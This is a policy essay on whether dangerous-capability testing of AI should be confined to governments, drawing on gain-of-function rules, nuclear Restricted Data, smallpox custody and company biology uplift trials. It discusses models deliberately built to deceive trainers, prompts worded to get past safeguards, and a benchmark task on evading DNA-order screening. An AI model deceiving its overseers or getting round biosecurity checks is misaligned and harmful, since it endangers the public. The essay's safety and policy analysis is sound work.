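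The purpose of review has changed since P3CO. The HHS group could approve creating an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen if it thought the knowledge was worth the risk. The new board must ensure that a project won't produce a banned outcome, and the risk plan must include any changes to the experiment needed to prevent one.

The board was due by 18 October 2026 and guidance for institutions by 17 November. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. It is unclear whether the agencies met the autumn deadlines. The 2025 suspensions continue until the guidance and the review system exist, so some projects have been on hold for about eighteen months.

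### More dangerous than what?

In October 2022, scientists at Boston University described a hybrid coronavirus made by putting Omicron's spike protein on the original strain of the COVID virus. The hybrid killed 80% of infected mice, while the original strain killed all of the mice infected with it and Omicron killed none. News outlets announced a deadly new strain, and NIH rebuked the university for not seeking permission, as Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) recounts.

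The university replied that the virus had gained no function because the hybrid was less lethal than the original strain. The hybrid was less lethal than that strain, but it was far more lethal to mice than Omicron, the variant then circulating. P3CO covered germs that someone had made more transmissible or more virulent, but this definition didn't specify which parent a hybrid should be compared with.

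The phrase "reasonably anticipated" also caused problems. One expert told GAO it could mean that a dangerous result was either more likely than not or certain. HHS officials admitted that more clarity would help. NIH officials said the criteria were well defined, although the institute that made all three referrals had written its own guidance on applying them.

The 2026 policy is clearer on this point. Research counts as "potentially" dangerous if experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they think it possible but highly unlikely. However, the reference to societal consequences makes the policy vague again, and reviewers should weigh those consequences against any contribution to new medicines, according to a footnote. Honest reviewers could easily disagree about whether an experiment is banned. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed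 Reviews* quotes Lipsitch as saying the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive".

One argument for broad wording is that it can cover organisms nobody has made yet, which a list can't. Earlier policies relied largely on a list of germs, and *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the new one as a move to judging research by its potential consequences. But the new rules may also cover work that few people worry about. About half of the suspended projects involve tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

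### Private money

Boston University also told NIH that it had paid for the experiments itself, and that federal grants had only helped to develop the tools. P3CO applied to proposals for HHS funding, so it was at least plausible that the policy did not cover the experiments.

Funding conditions appeal to governments because they don't require a new law, but they don't bind institutions that take no government money. The advisory board raised the issue of privately funded work in 2016, and ten years later a footnote in the new policy acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take legislation. Until then, the policy applies funding conditions as broadly as it can. An institution that takes federal life-sciences money must also look for such research in its privately funded projects and report it every year. An institution that takes none is only "strongly encouraged"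 to do something similar, and is warned that refusal may count against it if it later applies for federal money.

The same gap exists in screening orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a virus. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that the executive branch has designed a workable system for federally funded science and that Congress needs to extend it to everyone else.

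Because the United States ban applies to public funding, its effect is nearly the opposite of a government-only rule. It covers scientists in federal laboratories as well as universities, but a privately funded company can still carry out a banned experiment if it complies with other law, including registration if the pathogen is a select agent. Supporters of the ban did not want this outcome, and the policy asks officials to explore ways of reaching private research.

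### Scientists who report on themselves

Before the pandemic, NIH funded EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Some of the experiments used hybrid viruses, so NIH required EcoHealth to report immediately if one grew more than ten times as well as its parent. In October 2021 NIH said that mice infected with a hybrid had become sicker than mice given the parent virus, and that EcoHealth had not reported this immediately. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in 2018. A progress report due in September 2019 did not reach NIH until August 2021. Whether or not EcoHealth reported the mouse results on time, NIH was relying on the organisation it funded to report problems.

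The 2026 policy still relies on scientists' own reports but does more to check them. An official at each institution must certify every application, and a scientist whose work turns out to meet the definition of banned research must stop and tell the funder within 24 hours. Failure to recognise and report such work can cost up to five years of federal life-sciences funding. Funders must also look for dangerous proposals that applicants have not declared as such.

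The national board may audit up to 25% of scientists' attestations that their work is not dangerous. Even if it audits the full 25% at random, a false attestation has a 75% chance of escaping the audit, and auditors may miss some of the false ones they examine. The threat of losing five years of funding probably does more than the audit to keep scientists honest. It may also push cautious scientists to submit harmless work for review, which would lengthen the queue.

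Starting with the scientist is reasonable, because the scientist usually knows best what an experiment might do and a central board would need an enormous staff to read every biology proposal. But outsiders can check the board's judgment only if they can see it, and P3CO did badly on this. HHS would not publicly describe its reviewers' qualifications, partly because staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. Those threats are a good reason to withhold names, but a weaker reason to withhold how the group applied its criteria. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that by December 2025 HHS had still not carried out GAO's 2023 recommendations on clearer terms and more openness. The new board must confirm that its members have no conflicts of interest and publish a yearly report on its recommendations, which would be an improvement.

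### Are the rules too broad?

Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told reporters that the 2026 policy on gain-of-function research was intended to chill all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would impede the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, prefers spending on safer facilities and better training to prohibiting the research.

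Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed for its 2026 report said gain-of-function research had advanced the understanding of germs, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments for particular viruses. One expert who thought it had helped said that scientists used such methods to grow the COVID virus quickly in cells and test whether a vaccine worked. Another, who disagreed, said that medicines come from studying threats found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a mutation found in the laboratory will ever appear outside it.

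None of the literature GAO reviewed identified an illness or outbreak that had definitely resulted from this research. One expert was convinced that COVID-19 had resulted from it, and another thought a laboratory accident was possible but not the only plausible explanation. Defenders of strict rules can fairly say that the lack of a confirmed case is limited comfort when a single accident might kill millions. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which announced the new policy, likewise justified the ban by the danger to American lives. This argument seems sound as a case for some special review, but it is much harder to see how it supports the long suspension of research on a slow-spreading, treatable disease.

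### Is training a dangerous model the same kind of experiment?

Several writers on AI safety have compared eliciting dangerous AI capabilities to gain-of-function research. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) distinguishes applying an off-the-shelf method, such as ordinary fine-tuning of an existing model, from work so new that producing the dangerous capability would itself be a research contribution. The paper suggests that such novel work could fairly be compared to virologists' gain-of-function experiments, especially when it yields a powerful model with many uses, and that it may call for very tight security and a thorough risk assessment. Without mentioning viruses, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly says that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, as opposed to just testing them, could be sensitive to share.

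The analogy works best for further training aimed at harm, such as OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss on biology. Like the ferret studies, the retraining deliberately made something more dangerous in order to study it, and it produced both a dangerous object and a method for making another. The Boston dispute over the right baseline also arises here. The retrained gpt-oss was more dangerous than the version OpenAI released but less capable than o3, which the company already had, so whether it "gained" anything that mattered depends on which model a regulator compares it with.

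A harder case is research that deliberately builds a flaw into a model. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a proposal from researchers at Anthropic, argues for creating small demonstrations of dangerous failures, such as models that trick the people training them, because there is little direct evidence about how such failures arise. The forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* says that building parts of the abilities a model would need to disempower humans is obviously gain-of-function research, but asks how else anyone could learn to detect a model assembling them. Virologists defend their experiments in much the same way. The danger depends heavily on the model used, since a small one that deceives its trainers in a toy setting could do little harm if it escaped.

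Prompting an existing model is different because it leaves the weights unchanged, and if the model is public, anyone else could ask the same question. It is closer to collecting and studying a wild virus, which P3CO expressly exempted as surveillance. Publishing the prompt or the answer may still be dangerous, but that is a reason to control information rather than to treat the test as the creation of a new hazard. Removing a model's refusals falls somewhere between prompting and creating a new hazard, because it adds no knowledge but makes the model more useful to someone who steals it.

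The comparison also weakens in other ways. An enhanced virus that leaks can spread without anyone intending it, while a stolen chatbot usually does harm only if someone wants to misuse it, though AI agents that can act on their own narrow this difference. An enhanced virus may never exist unless a scientist makes it, but companies release stronger models every few months whether or not anyone tests them, so refusing to test removes less of the danger. AI test results can also be useful immediately, as OpenAI's were when it decided to release gpt-oss, whereas scientists still disagree about whether the ferret studies led to any vaccine.

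In the satire *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) retells recent escapes by AI systems as leaks of engineered viruses and imagines how the public would react. She points out that several levels of government and institutional rules already bind her field, and mocks AI companies for regulating themselves. Her criticism is fair up to a point, but virology's rules are less complete than she suggests because they leave a gap for privately funded research.

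The 2026 policy places few limits on AI. It doesn't ban purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. An AI company could therefore train a model to give better advice on enhancing a virus without breaching the policy. The policy does apply if researchers plan to make the designed organism in a laboratory. For research that stays computational, the White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

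P3CO's fourth criterion would be a good starting point for a regulator borrowing from these rules. Before training a model for harm, testers would have to show that no safer method could answer the question. Often a safer method would be enough. If prompting alone shows that a model can give dangerous help, there may be no need to train it for harm. If prompting finds nothing, the testers have a stronger case for that training, because a determined attacker might succeed where they failed.

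Funding conditions would be much less useful for overseeing AI development. Most university virologists need federal grants, so the government can set conditions on their work without asking Congress. The largest AI companies raise their money from investors and customers, so a rule on how they train dangerous models would first require the kind of legislation that American biosecurity policy still lacks.

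## Nuclear weapons data and smallpox virus, two subjects reserved to the state

Two subjects already have something close to a government-only rule. In the United States, the federal government controls information about how to design and build nuclear weapons, no matter who produced it. Only two laboratories in the world are authorized to keep the virus that causes smallpox, an eradicated disease. The nuclear rule applies whoever pays for the work, so a company can't avoid it by using private money, as it can avoid the policy on gain-of-function research.

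### Secret in anyone's hands

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of information called Restricted Data, and the 1954 act that replaced it kept the category. The Department of Energy defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of "special nuclear material" (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Data leaves the category only when the government declassifies or removes it.

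Most government secrets are secret because an official decided to classify them. The words "all data" in the definition of Restricted Data make nuclear information secret from the moment it exists, so lawyers call it "born secret" or "born classified". A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home from library books could have produced Restricted Data without seeing a secret document.

The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* makes it a crime for a person to share such data if they have reason to believe it will help a foreign nation or injure the United States. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, or life if the person intends that result. The offence covers people who hold the data "lawfully or unlawfully", so lawful possession is not in itself a defence.

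Current regulations soften the doctrine considerably. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, officials may classify new information only if they can reasonably expect its release to cause undue risk to national security. They must consider whether experts already know it so widely that classifying it would discredit the system, and if they have significant doubt, they can't classify it. When a private party generated the information, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy can make the decision, and must do so in writing. The department must then announce publicly that it has classified something, but it need not say what.

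The regulations also set presumptions for many subjects. Detailed weapon designs, the weak points of American weapons and the critical steps in making bomb material are presumed secret. Basic science, including mathematics, biology and medicine, is presumed open, as are the general effects of nuclear explosions and most information on civilian power reactors. Officials may not classify anything to hide lawbreaking, spare someone embarrassment or restrain competition.

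Neither the offence of passing on Restricted Data nor the related offence of acquiring it with harmful intent clearly forbids a company from asking its own model about nuclear bombs. But if the model produced a correct and detailed design, the company would take a serious legal risk by publishing the transcript or sending it to an outside evaluator. It is also unclear how the rule on private information would apply, because the company would have generated the design privately but the government might have classified the same design decades ago.

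The company would usually not know whether the design was correct, because the reference answers are secret, and its staff could not show the transcript to an uncleared physicist to find out. So the law leaves a company free to test whether its model refuses questions about weapons, but makes it very hard to test whether the model can answer them correctly.

### An uplift test from the 1960s

The government has no such difficulty, and one of its weapons laboratories ran an experiment that looks a lot like a modern capability test. In 1964, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only published sources. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left in 1966. The project became known as the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown number of countries that might follow the first four nuclear powers. It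 is described by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified records.

The physicists needed security clearances even though they were forbidden to look at anything classified, because any design they produced would be classified from the moment it existed. They communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that they couldn't tell from an expert's expression that they were on the right track. By the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had a design. They didn't learn that it would probably have worked until after their final briefing at Livermore, when one of the laboratory's weapons designers told them that the explosion would have been of roughly the same order as Hiroshima.

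The Livermore experiment resembled the control arm of an AI uplift study, where people work without a model. It measured what capable newcomers could do without secret information. They could do a great deal, but they were not typical newcomers. The laboratory hired selectively and, by its own account, they were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

Designing a bomb on paper was also a small part of building one. The experimenters' report estimated that a plant to produce the plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus around $10 million a year to run, and would need a staff of several hundred. The National Security Archive still regards access to bomb material as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. The experiment therefore suggests that secrecy about simple bomb designs did less to limit that spread than control of the material. It is weaker evidence about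 hydrogen bombs, which the physicists saw no way to design credibly without a test explosion.

The public learned very little from this. Officials briefed on the experiment could say that the physicists had succeeded using only open sources, but every other detail was secret. The summary report came out in the 1990s, heavily censored, and the Energy Department still withholds even the list of published works that the physicists read. Its motive is reasonable, since the next group could use the list as a reading guide, but outsiders can't check how the laboratory reached its conclusion.

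### The magazine and the hydrogen bomb

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing American monthly, sent the Energy Department an article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the technical details. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. He pieced the design together from published material, visits to weapons plants and interviews. He and his editors wanted to show that official secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons without protecting anyone.

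The department replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. When the editors refused, the government went to court. On 26 March the judge granted an injunction against publication, a very rare step in the United States, where courts presume any advance ban on publication to be unconstitutional.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) did not think Morland's article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because that would take large, sophisticated industry and a team of able scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches and develop the weapon sooner. Only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American test, which he took as a sign that the information was harder to obtain than Morland said.

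The judge argued mainly that a later court could correct the mistake if he wrongly stopped the article, but wrongly allowing it might lead to thermonuclear war, which nobody could undo. People who favour confining AI elicitation often reason this way. The argument is serious, but it works only if the ban keeps the information from spreading. It also needs some estimate of how likely the disaster is, because otherwise a remote chance of catastrophe would justify almost any ban.

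The ban failed within six months. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, a government laboratory near Chicago, wrote to a senator complaining that the government's court papers had in effect confirmed Morland's design. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, the department classified their letter, and seven newspapers published it anyway. A researcher then found two detailed weapons reports on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory, because officials had declassified them by mistake. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much of the design as a hobby. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November.

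No higher court ever ruled on whether the government can make a private person's ideas secret from the moment they are conceived. But the case shows two weaknesses in the rule. The government could not enforce it without showing everyone that the article should be taken seriously, and the holders of the secret leaked it themselves, much as the army's laboratory at Dugway shipped live anthrax.

The government also claimed that public facts could become secret once someone had selected and combined them. Warren largely agreed, noting that Morland had needed skill to recognise what was relevant. Language models routinely select and combine facts in this way. If the government's theory is right, a model's answer could be Restricted Data even when every fact in it came from a public web page. A company could therefore reduce this risk, but not remove it, by keeping secret documents out of its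 training data.

Warren had some sympathy with a brief in which the Federation of American Scientists predicted similar cases in other fields. The Federation gave the example of recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms. It said this work might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish, while also raising questions that the public badly needed to discuss.

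### How the government tested Claude

The best evidence on whether a company and a nuclear agency can share this work comes from Anthropic's project with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The project began in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA experts were trying to get weapons information out of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret computing environment. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released two months after the project started.

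NNSA staff did the elicitation because they knew the right answers and had permission to discuss them. After a year, by Anthropic's account, the agency gave the company a list of warning signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a secrecy level that let Anthropic's staff read it, and they used it to build a classifier that examines conversations with Claude as they happen.

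NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic would not hand over its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial conversations. NNSA supplied some example prompts and Anthropic generated more from them, over 300 in all according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, and NNSA checked whether it had classified them correctly.

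The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures are good, but they come from a small and unusual sample. If every error was a missed harmful prompt, about 73% of the prompts were harmful, since missing 5.2% of them produced an error rate of 3.8% across the whole test. In a test of 300, that would be roughly 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and 80 harmless ones. Zero false alarms in 80 harmless prompts is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%. At that rate, 100,000 innocent conversations about nuclear subjects would produce close to 4,000 false alarms.

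The classifier did raise false alarms in real use. When Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the launch that August, Anthropic was already running the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. It wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, which a second system cleared by summarising groups of flagged conversations. It also caught some of Anthropic's testers, who were sending harmful prompts without knowing the classifier was there. That is encouraging, but the company gave no detection or false-alarm rates for live traffic, and its testers' prompts were openly harmful, whereas a spy would presumably try to disguise the question.

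The project weakens the objection that companies need dangerous material to build safeguards. The state sent back warning signs, which the company used to build a working classifier without seeing any weapons secrets. This worked partly because the classifier only has to identify what a conversation is about, not check whether the physics is right.

The arrangement was also slow and voluntary. The two sides began building safeguards only after a year of testing, and companies now release new models every few months. Anthropic reported the classifier's scores but not what NNSA found when it questioned the models, so the public and outside scientists can't check how dangerous the models were.

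Anthropic offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. When it later announced work with the Energy Department, it listed the classifier among its past projects and said it hoped to expand the relationship. Other companies also work inside the nuclear monopoly. In June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing system for secret Restricted Data, set up with Amazon Web Services. The state decides who may enter and what they may see, but it relies on private firms for much of the technology, so the arrangement is closer to supervised access than to work done by officials alone.

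### Smallpox and its relative

The smallpox monopoly covers a physical object rather than information. Two authorised repositories hold the virus, and scientists need approval through the World Health Organization to do research with it. Inspecting two sites should be far simpler than inspecting the many covered by the American select-agent rules. Even so, vials of the virus found in a government building near Washington in 2014 had been forgotten there for decades, outside both repositories.

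A more basic challenge came in 2018, when a university team with company funding published its synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. A dispute followed over the work. Making horsepox doesn't prove that the team could make smallpox, but the team did it without needing anything from the two repositories. Guarding the repositories protects against smallpox only as long as they are the practical source of the virus.

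### Could biology or hacking be reserved in the same way?

Both monopolies have relied on few parties holding the data or the virus. AI elicitation meets this condition only for a short time. Before release, only a handful of companies have the most capable models, and a government could supervise all of them. Once open-weight models catch up, it becomes impossible to count the people who could run the same test.

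Decades of rules have also given nuclear secrecy a fairly clear boundary. Few people outside weapons work need the detailed design of a warhead, and a classifier can pick out most conversations about one. It is much harder to draw such a boundary in biology, because the knowledge that helps someone grow a dangerous virus also helps vaccine makers. A ban on eliciting it would restrict a lot of medical work. Hacking may have no usable boundary, because a tester looking for a flaw to repair takes nearly all the steps an attacker takes before the attack itself.

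Under government notices from 1967 and 1972, researchers could study new ways of separating isotopes, a step in making bomb material, without secrecy until a method showed reasonable potential to produce practical quantities. A similar rule would suit AI tests better than secrecy from the start. Companies could do the first round of elicitation and call in the state when a model showed real skill. But companies have an interest in not finding dangerous capabilities, and they would decide when they had found enough to report.

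A workforce with clearances is easier to build in the nuclear field than elsewhere, because the state employs or contracts most of the people who know the subject. Livermore cleared its young physicists. The FBI checks people who handle select agents, but those checks don't bind them to secrecy. Intelligence agencies have hackers with clearances, but much of the best talent works in private firms. American officials are considering clearances for some code-breaking research. Clearances also restrict what people can share with those they work with. *The Progressive*'s lawyers accepted clearances and then could not tell their clients what they had heard in closed hearings. A cleared tester at an AI company might likewise be unable to tell the colleague training the model why an answer was dangerous.

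Difficulty of replication probably matters most. Nuclear information leaked repeatedly despite the state monopoly, but the need for plutonium or enriched uranium stopped most would-be bomb makers. Elicitation produces information, so the most directly relevant part of the nuclear precedent is the control of information, which worked least well. Biology still has a physical barrier, since someone with a correct protocol also needs equipment, materials and practical skill, though the horsepox synthesis suggests that this barrier is getting lower. Hacking tools have almost no physical barrier, so a thief who copies one can run it the same day.

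A government-only rule is therefore easiest to justify for a narrow part of biology, such as eliciting help with making smallpox or its close relatives. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask a model for that, and a state laboratory could do the testing and send companies unclassified warning signs, as NNSA did for Claude. Confining all biological elicitation to government would be much harder to justify on this evidence, and the nuclear precedent barely supports confining cyber elicitation.

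## Biology uplift tests run by AI companies

Anthropic already leaves some of its weapons testing to governments. When it released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it did not run its own tests on chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The US National Nuclear Security Administration handled the radiological and nuclear testing and, according to Anthropic, shared only high-level metrics and guidance. For chemical weapons, the company drew on analysis by the British and American government institutes. It did run its own extensive biological weapons tests, with several contractors, because it regards a pandemic as one of the worst things a model could help to cause. A rule confining elicitation to public bodies would therefore remove more of the company's work in biology than in the other weapons fields.

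### Four kinds of test

The cheapest tests are question sets, in which testers put written questions to the model and compare its score with that of human experts. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, covers problems that come up in virology laboratories, and experts average about 22% on it. A model's multiple-choice selections are harmless on their own, though the answer key may not be. Open questions produce written answers, which contain more information. Anthropic used a set of 33 open questions on biological weapons, written by staff at the consultancy Deloitte, and outside experts had to read and grade every answer.

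*ABC-Bench* gives models tools and three tasks to finish on a computer. One task is to get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders. Nobody has published a method for this, so a model that succeeds may have produced something both new and dangerous. Every model that gave answers beat the median human expert. In three laboratory trials, an OpenAI model also wrote code that made a robot do a routine job correctly each time.

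*ABC-Bench* also shows how much an outside tester needs the company's help. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at the task about DNA orders, even though SecureBio had worded the prompt to hide its purpose. A government tester with access only to the public versions would not have learned whether those models could do the task.

In a planning trial, people without expertise draft plans for obtaining a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Experts then write notes on what is wrong with the plans. The trial leaves behind both the plans and the notes, and the notes are arguably more dangerous because a reader could use them to correct the plans' mistakes.

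Wet-laboratory trials come closest to real conditions. Participants do practical work at a bench with harmless substitutes for dangerous materials. The substitutes pose little risk afterwards, but the chat logs record where novices got stuck and what helped them continue, and the participants keep any skills they gained.

Anthropic uses the cheaper tests mainly to rule out danger. If a model does badly on them, the company can be fairly confident that the model is below the threshold. Showing that a model has crossed a threshold is harder and usually takes a trial with people. METR (2026) points out that models now beat experts on most biology question sets. The cheaper tests can therefore no longer give a company much reassurance, and it needs more of the tests that leave hazardous material behind.

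### The planning trial for Claude Opus 4

As of July 2025, Anthropic was the only one of seven leading companies to have reported a trial with human participants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans on the key steps of a real attempt.

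The control group scored 25% on average. People with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, which Anthropic reports as uplifts of 1.70 and 2.53 times. Every participant still made critical errors.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was about 2.5 times, which was too close to the lower threshold to be conclusive. With so few participants, the control group could easily have averaged 22% instead of 25%, and the Opus 4 group's 63% would then have been an uplift of 2.86 times.

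No model, however dangerous, could have reached the upper threshold of a fivefold uplift in this trial. People without the model scored 25%, so even a perfect score with it would have been only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a rise of 0.8 in the raw score, was also impossible to meet, because the control group's score left room for a rise of only 0.75.

Deloitte's specialists also questioned the models over three days and thought that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task and 0.72 on another, and Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as a sign of danger. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards on Opus 4, and released it with them and Sonnet 4 with the ordinary ones.

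Anthropic calls the stricter set of safeguards AI Safety Level 3. It includes classifiers for a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic says it also includes more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are very large files, this limit would slow a thief down and give the company a better chance of noticing.

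A government's verdict would probably have been enough for the release decision, since Anthropic acted on a finding that it couldn't rule the danger out, and a state laboratory could have reported that. But Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had decided to prepare the safeguards after its previous launch. The earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was well below the threshold but had improved at some of the biology tests. Anthropic needed the model's scores to see that warning, because a verdict of "below the threshold" would not have shown the improvement.

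### What OpenAI learned by training a model for harm

In August 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to release gpt-oss, which it couldn't take back once released. Wallace and colleagues therefore gave extra weight to what gpt-oss would add beyond the open-weight models people could already download. They compared it with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, all from Chinese developers.

The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained for harm was generally the most capable of the models compared on biology, but not by much. On SecureBio's tests it did about as well as OpenAI's o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. On most of OpenAI's own tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the ordinary gpt-oss. OpenAI trained only its own model for harm, so the rival models' scores probably understate what a determined attacker could get out of them.

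OpenAI's testing also produced a finding about how to build models. The company had roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's training. It found no clear difference in biology between gpt-oss and o4-mini, which performs about as well in general and had no such cut, so that amount of filtering had apparently achieved little. OpenAI would not have learned this from a yes-or-no decision on release.

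The state could reasonably have made the decision to release gpt-oss, since it was irreversible and OpenAI had a commercial interest in the answer. But the state would have had difficulty getting the evidence it needed to decide. Wallace and colleagues used the same training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, and they compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that never refused. A public laboratory would have had to borrow both, or use weaker methods and risk underestimating the worst case. OpenAI's staff might have ended up doing much the same work at the public laboratory.

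### From written plans to the laboratory

Someone who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial with eight people and basic tasks. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the trial found no evidence that Claude helped, but the people without Claude also did surprisingly well, which left little room for improvement.

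*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes another test, run by a government laboratory, Los Alamos National Laboratory, on ten of its employees who had never worked at a biology bench. Five had OpenAI's o1 as well as the internet, and all ten attempted a common three-day procedure. Three of the five with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least that large in favour of the o1 group would occur about 26% of the time.

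After a second attempt, four of the five people with o1 had succeeded. The control group's total is unclear because Romero-Severson and colleagues describe one further success, which would make two, but give the total as three. Scientists also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare.

The pilot was more informative about how people use a model. An earlier version of ChatGPT that handled video and speech repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press red buttons on equipment that had none. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such trials should focus on how a model helps, because people vary too much for small trials to reach statistical significance.

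In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) sought a statistically significant result with a much larger trial. Working mainly at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, they recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with safe materials. Nobody told the participants what to use or how to use it.

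Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). On the task with the clearest difference, 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, but this gap could be due to chance. People with AI also tended to get further before failing. A larger share of the AI group had got through at 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues tracked.

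Too few participants finished for the main comparison to show much. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI reduced success.

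More skilled users might have gotten more help from the models. Two fifths of the people with AI never showed it a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. The effect looks much larger when the work is entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

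In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) warn against comparing such figures directly because the tasks are so different. They also describe a later analysis, according to which laboratory trials understate the risk because current models can accurately guide a user through some very demanding work. Hong and colleagues say their own result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

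No company held back a model release to wait for this trial. METR counted four new frontier models that appeared while it was running, and the results came out six months after it ended. The results surprised most experts, and several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests are a good guide. This one cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year.

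Laboratory trials would be the easiest part of the work to hand over to a government. They are already too slow for most release decisions, so having a government run them would delay the companies little, and the companies mainly need a few percentages from them. METR suggests that government AI institutes could run the trials, or that companies could pool money to pay for them.

Active Site does not sell AI models and is not part of the state. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for its trial and had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but the funders had no authority over the trial's design. A rule restricting such tests to accredited organisations could have allowed the trial, whereas a rule restricting them to government institutions would have stopped it unless Los Alamos or a similar institution had found the staff to run it.

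### Company results from 2026

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe a large planning trial at Amazon that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants in the biology part had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Some planned an attack without the language model, then revised the plan with it on a second day. Others either never used the model or had it from the start. This design let Amazon measure how much the model helped people write a plan separately from how much it helped them improve one. Experts who didn't know which group a plan came from judged how accurate and complete it was and how likely each stage was to work.

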